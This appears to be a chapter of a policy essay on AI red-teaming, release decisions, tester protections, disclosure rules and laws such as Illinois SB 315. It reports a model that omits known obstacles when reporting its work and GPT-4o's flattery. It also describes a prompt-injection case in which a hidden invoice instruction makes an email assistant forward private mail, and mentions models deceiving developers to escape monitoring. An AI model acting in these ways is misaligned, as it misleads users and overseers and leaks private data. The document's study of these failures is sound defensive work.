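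The successor came out on 17 November, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). If GPT-6.1 would otherwise have come out in October, the cancellation amounted to a delay of two and a half to seven weeks for customers.

GPT-6.2 Astra still had a weakness in one of the areas that had stopped the release of GPT-6.1. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), as quoted in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra and a smaller model performed much like GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations but were "more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting their work". The comparison with GPT-6 doesn't show whether OpenAI had greatly reduced the problem since GPT-6.1 or had decided that what remained was acceptable.

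OpenAI followed its measurements in both the GPT-4o and GPT-6.1 decisions. It launched GPT-4o, which had good metrics, despite testers' bad impressions, and it didn't launch GPT-6.1, which had bad evaluation results. The second decision may be a big improvement on the first, but it doesn't test OpenAI's 2025 promise to stop a launch because of testers' judgment even when the metrics look good.

### Authority over a release and freedom to publish

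Only people with access to GPT-6.1 before its release could have provided the evidence that stopped the release. A university group would have gotten access in October, along with everyone else. Internal testers can influence a release decision before it is final, but the company can overrule, reassign or dismiss them.

Academics have no say in whether a company releases a product, but they can publish without the product manager's agreement. If a professor had noticed GPT-4o's flattery on the Friday, she could have run the comparison of 40 conversations through the public service over the weekend and posted the result by Monday. OpenAI wouldn't have had to act on it. But although the company had launched the update despite its own testers' doubts, it withdrew it within days, partly because of users' feedback.

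Contract testers can face the disadvantages of both company and academic testers: they have no authority over the release, they often can't publish, and their boss may want the client's next contract. The two contractors in China came under pressure from their superiors, and neither seems to have had anywhere else to take the finding.

### Protecting a finding from the people it inconveniences

Companies can protect findings by changing whom testers report to, by making someone sign for the risks the company accepts, or by giving someone the power to delay the release. No study seems to have compared these options, so companies have to choose by considering how each would have worked in cases like the ones above.

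| Protection | What it prevents | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Testers report to someone outside the product team | A product manager quietly burying a finding | The senior person also wants the launch, or is too busy to read the report |
| A named person signs for each accepted risk | A risk that everyone knew about and nobody chose | Signing becomes routine |
| Someone can delay the release | A launch before anyone has looked at a serious doubt | The person is afraid to use the power, or uses it so often that colleagues find ways around it |

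A separate reporting line would have helped the Chinese tester whose boss hinted that the defenders should win, because he could have taken the finding to someone who didn't share the boss's interest. The Defense Science Board thought a similar line had helped the US Navy's submarine red team last. But a reporting line doesn't ensure that decision-makers act on what they hear. OpenAI's decision-makers heard the testers' doubts about GPT-4o and launched it anyway.

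Written acceptance would have been more useful there. Somebody would have had to write that expert testers disliked the model's behaviour, that nobody had found out why, and that the company was launching because users in a trial had liked it. The missing investigation would then have been hard to overlook. The record should also state what would reverse the decision, so that staff watching the launch know what to look for. Written acceptance is practical even for a company of ten people, and it protects the testers from later claims that they never mentioned the problem.

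The power to delay a release is the strongest protection and the most disruptive to use, so a company may find a limited version easier to accept. The email assistant's head of security could have the right to hold a release for up to five working days without giving proof, while any longer delay would need the chief executive's agreement. Five days is long enough to investigate most doubts and short enough that using the power once need not cause a serious dispute.

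The record of the assistant's unrepaired fault might be only a few lines long. The assistant reveals the names of its tools. An attacker could use them to plan a more serious attack, though the testers tried this for six hours without success. The head of product accepts the risk until 1 March. She has to decide again sooner if anyone reports an attack that uses the names or if the company switches on automatic sending.

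## What test reports disclose and how to judge them

A company that releases a product also decides how much to tell outsiders about its tests. Records of the faults it accepted usually stay inside the company. Customers, regulators and the public get a shorter document or none.

### Four reports on the same fault

Suppose testers find that a hidden instruction in an invoice makes an email assistant forward private mail. A contractor's report to the client would include the invoice, the build number and the whole conversation, because the engineers need them to reproduce the fault. A system card, which a developer publishes with a model to describe its abilities, risks and tests, might include only one sentence about prompt-injection problems that the company has since addressed. An independent evaluator might report how often the underlying model follows hidden instructions, but leave out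 details that the developer wanted removed. An academic paper would give attack success rates for several public models in a simulated inbox, usually with the code.

| Report | Who approves it | What is usually missing | Could an outsider repeat the test? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidential client report | The testing firm writes it; the client decides who reads it | Anything outside the contract | Only a firm that the client hires |
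| System-card passage | The developer | Hours, number of attempts, who paid, often the exact version | Rarely |
| Independent evaluator's report | The evaluator, though some developers can redact it or must approve it | The confidential evidence behind the conclusions | Partly, if the evaluator publishes its tasks |
| Academic paper | The researchers and their reviewers | The filters and software of a real product; attacks that failed | Usually for open models, less often for closed ones |

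The client report contains the best evidence, but hardly anyone sees it. A bank considering the email assistant could ask to read the report under a confidentiality agreement. If the seller refuses, the bank should at least ask for the scope page and the build number. A clean report on last year's build, or on the assistant without its attachment reader, would be of little use.

Academic papers are the easiest to check, but checking them can still be difficult. Charnock and colleagues point out that replication depends on stable access to the same model after newer versions have replaced it. If a developer withdraws a closed model in March, nobody can repeat a test from January, even with all the code. Researchers who test a model with public weights don't have this problem.

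Some independent evaluators also review a developer's reasoning. In October and November 2026, METR published reviews of the misalignment and automated research sections of Anthropic's August risk report. A year earlier, it had published its recommendations on OpenAI's safety experiments for gpt-oss, along with OpenAI's follow-up. System cards would be more useful if they also included evaluators' recommendations and the developer's follow-up, so that readers could see which advice the developer had taken.

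### Good and bad reasons for withholding details

Developers and testers have legitimate reasons to keep some things out of a public report, but they can usually publish something in their place.

- **Dangerous detail.** A working jailbreak for questions about biological weapons could help someone build one. The report can still give the type of attack, the effort it took and whether it works on the released version.
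- **Faults that nobody has repaired.** Publishing these early helps attackers. Testers can agree on a date after which they may publish anyway, as security researchers often do.
- **Customer data.** Transcripts from real use may contain private messages. Testers can publish counts, or reproduce the failure with invented messages.
- **Test questions.** Once questions are public, a developer may train on them, even by accident. An evaluator can publish a sample and give a second evaluator the full set.
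- **Trade secrets.** Details of a model's design or filters could help competitors. An outside evaluator can still publish its conclusions about them.

Companies also have less respectable reasons to publish little. Charnock and colleagues list reputational damage among the risks of giving evaluators more access, and a published finding can also be used in a lawsuit. In November 2026, ITPro reported that California was suing OpenAI. The state's attorney general described the Hugging Face attack as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". A company that expects such a suit has a motive to publish less, which is a good argument for making some disclosures compulsory.

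Legitimate reasons for withholding details do not normally justify hiding how long the testers worked, who paid them or which version they tested. METR summarises a March 2026 project in one sentence: one staff member spent three weeks attacking a subset of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities. This discloses the team size, duration, target and result without helping an attacker.

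Deciding whether to disclose what the testers left out is harder. If the email assistant's owner announces that nobody tested it in Portuguese, some attackers will switch to Portuguese. But customers in Brazil need to know about the gap, and attackers can find it themselves in a few minutes. The owner should probably disclose it and, if the risk is serious, not offer the assistant in Portuguese until someone has tested it in that language.

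### Testing without the developer's permission

An outsider can also test a released product without a contract. Suppose a student opens an account with the email assistant and sends herself messages with hidden instructions. She risks only her own mail, but she may be breaking terms of service that forbid users to get around safeguards. The company's software may suspend her account after 40 attempts, ending the experiment. She may also worry that the company will sue her if she publishes.

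*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), by Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, proposes two voluntary commitments to protect people who do good-faith research in the public interest. Under a legal safe harbour, a company promises not to take legal action against such research, provided the researcher follows established practice for disclosing security flaws. Under a technical safe harbour, it promises not to close the researcher's account for such work. Each promise covers only one of these risks, so a student with only the legal promise could still lose her account halfway through her research.

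According to the paper, the most important condition is that companies should not decide at their "sole discretion" who is acting in good faith, which Meta and Anthropic did at the time. Otherwise, a company that dislikes a finding could withdraw the protection afterwards. Companies reasonably worry that a criminal caught stealing data could claim to be a researcher. Conditions that an outsider can check, such as using only one's own accounts and reporting the flaw promptly, would deal with much of this. Even so, a company can't promise that a prosecutor or another company won't act.

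A second paper by Longpre and colleagues, *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), covers what should happen after an outsider finds a flaw. It proposes a standard form for flaw reports and rules of conduct for researchers, so that a company can reproduce and rank a flaw quickly. It also recommends that developers run disclosure programmes that cover many kinds of flaw and include legal protection. Finally, it proposes shared infrastructure for passing a report on to everyone the flaw may affect, since many products use the same models. If the student's attack exploits the underlying model, the assistant's owner can't repair it, and other companies that built products on that model also need to hear about the flaw.

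The bounties that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have introduced or expanded since 2025 give outsiders somewhere to send a report and sometimes pay for it. But they are narrower than Longpre and colleagues wanted, because each company pays only for the faults it lists. They also do not protect testers from suspension or legal action for work outside the bounty's rules.

### Duties to test, to be audited and to publish

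Laws and agreements on AI safety can require a developer to test a model, let an outsider audit the company, or publish the findings, but few require all three.

| Rule | Test the model | Have an outside audit | Publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Yes, including adversarial testing | No | No |
| Illinois, SB 315 | As the developer's own framework describes | Yes, every year from 2028 | Summaries of risk assessments; a redacted audit report |
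| New York, RAISE Act | No fixed test | No | Safety practices |
| California, SB 813 | No | Voluntary | No duty on developers |
| California, AB 1405 | No | No, but auditors must register from 2029 | No; the report goes to the audited company |
| White House Accord (voluntary) | Monitor capabilities and alignment | Yes | No |

Article 55 of the EU AI Act applies to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", roughly the most capable ones. Their developers must evaluate them, including by conducting and documenting adversarial tests to find and reduce those risks. The article doesn't set a number of testing hours or require outside testers. Developers must keep a record of the tests for the EU's AI Office, but Article 55 doesn't require them to publish it. The EU's Code of Practice adds some detail for companies that sign it, such as the 20-day standard for outside evaluators.

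According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), Illinois is the first state to require independent safety audits of the most advanced models, and it based much of the law on California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. The audit rules in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) cover developers with annual revenue above $500 million. When such a developer releases a new model, it must summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and how far outside evaluators took part. It can do this in a system card. But the law doesn't require it to state how long the evaluators had or which version they saw, so a developer could comply with a summary that tells readers little.

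The audit checks the company more than it tests the model. The auditor judges whether the developer has met the law's requirements, including following its own published framework for managing risk, and assesses its internal controls. An auditor could confirm all of this without trying to jailbreak the model. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the law as a move from documenting how a company manages risk to demonstrating that its processes work. That seems right, but a good audit is not evidence that a model resisted attack.

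Under the law, the developer chooses and pays the auditor, as Gujarat's factories did before the experiment. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, though it is unclear whether a joint business like the one between Anthropic and Accenture would count. Payment can't depend on the result. The law doesn't provide for random assignment of auditors or back-checks.

Illinois has stronger publication rules. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. It can redact material to protect trade secrets, security or public safety, or to comply with other laws, but it must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it safely can. This is a good rule for any test report, because readers can judge a gap better if they know, for example, that the developer removed three pages on filter design. The law also bans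 materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except those made reasonably and in good faith. According to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026), violations carry civil penalties, but private citizens can't sue under the law.

Illinois uses "catastrophic" only for certain kinds of incident, such as a cyberattack without human oversight, that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. Developers must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. These can include a model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring, if the deception greatly increases catastrophic risk, but not if it happens in a test designed to provoke it. This exception is sensible because testers would otherwise have a reason not to look for deception. But it also means that the state may learn of an alarming red-team finding only through a summary.

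California's two new laws regulate auditors but don't require anyone to hire them. One lets independent verification organisations apply for state recognition of their expertise (CalMatters, *SB 813*, 2026). The state has until January 2028 to write the criteria. The law expressly does not require developers to use such an organisation. Developers that do use one get a modest benefit, because a court hearing a lawsuit over harm can treat an audit that followed the state's standards as relevant, though not conclusive, evidence.

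AB 1405 has better rules on what a report should contain. The text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) requires an auditor to list anything within the scope that it didn't assess, and any serious gaps in its evidence or access. The auditor can't audit its own work, or take the job if a business relationship would reasonably be expected to impair its independence. That is broader than the Illinois wording, and a firm in Accenture's position would find it harder to satisfy. However, the law covers only audits of the controls a company needs to comply with state law, so it probably wouldn't cover an ordinary red-team engagement or the contractor who tests the email assistant.

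Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI made four commitments in the White House Accord of September 2026, which are quoted in the Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). Each company will monitor its models during training and deployment, have an internal team check the controls, work with an outside auditor or evaluator, and have a board committee oversee the results. The auditor's findings go to the committee, and none of the commitments mentions the public. Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that the accord sets no common testing method or auditor.

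The companies have since agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). These deadlines make it easier to notice a broken promise. But if the auditors' reports stay private, outsiders will learn only that each company hired an auditor.

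The email assistant's owner buys its model from another company, so probably none of these rules require the owner to publish a red-team report, and customers who want one will have to ask for it.

### Reading the system card for Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, covers tests by three outside bodies. It tells readers different things about each.

| | AISI | CAISI | Apollo Research |
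|---|---|---|---|
| Version tested | Stated: an early snapshot | Absent | Stated: two checkpoints |
| Time | Partly stated: three working days, but not how long AISI had access | Partly stated: a week each on biology and security, possibly the same week | Partly stated: dates of access, but not time spent testing |
| Subject | Stated: sabotage of AI safety research | Stated: biology and computer security | Stated: preliminary tests for misbehaviour |
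| Result | Stated: no sabotage found | Stated for security: previously unknown vulnerabilities in real software | Stated: no formal assessment |

In a short test with few scenarios, AISI didn't see an early version of Opus 4.6 sabotage safety research. AISI's later confirmation for the final model is reassuring but weaker evidence than a full repeat of the test. Saying "AISI found that Opus 4.6 doesn't sabotage research" would therefore overstate the results.

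AISI's comparison of refusal rates, 26 per cent for Opus 4.6 against 60 per cent for Opus 4.5, is more reliable. Even with only 100 independent interactions per model, chance would almost never produce a gap that large. A finding of no sabotage needs far more data to support it.

The vulnerabilities in CAISI's security work are evidence of what the model can do, so not knowing which version CAISI tested matters less than it would for a safety claim. If an earlier version could find them, the released one probably can too. If CAISI had found nothing, readers would need to know the version before treating the result as reassuring.

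Apollo gave no formal assessment, so only one outside body can be counted as having tested Opus 4.6 for misbehaviour and found none. Financial influence is a minor concern for all three tests because AISI and CAISI are government bodies and any fee Apollo charges doesn't depend on the result.

### A passage for the email assistant

Product announcements are often much thinner than that system card. The email assistant's owner might publish this invented passage:

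> Before launch, independent experts red-teamed the assistant for two weeks. They attempted hundreds of attacks, and we fixed all critical issues. Fewer than 1 per cent of attacks now succeed.

| Item | What the passage gives | Mark |
|---|---|---|
| Version tested | Some version before launch | Absent |
| Testers and payer | "Independent experts", without names or a payer | Partly stated |
| Hours | Two weeks, without the number of people | Partly stated |
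| Access | Nothing | Absent |
| Scope and omissions | Nothing | Absent |
| Attempts and grader | "Hundreds" of attempts, no grader | Partly stated |
| Fixes retested | A new success rate, perhaps from the old attacks | Partly stated |
| Right to publish | Nothing | Absent |

A careful reader can conclude only that some people attacked some version and that the company considered at least one problem critical. The owner could publish a much better passage without helping attackers:

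> The company paid an outside firm to test the release candidate for 360 hours over ten working days, with all filters on and no access to the model's internals. Working only in English and Spanish, testers looked for leaks of private mail, unwanted actions and harmful replies to users in distress. They found that hidden instructions could make the assistant forward private mail. After a repair, the firm made 300 new attempts, and a person checked the results. No mail leaked without the user's approval. But 9 of 20 test users approved a harmful email after repeated requests, so the assistant will launch without the ability to send email. The firm may publish its own account, except for details of unrepaired faults.

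This passage is more embarrassing than the original, but more useful to a customer. The bank could reasonably let its staff use the assistant to draft in English. It would have no basis for using the assistant in French, and it should ask for another test before the owner turns on sending.
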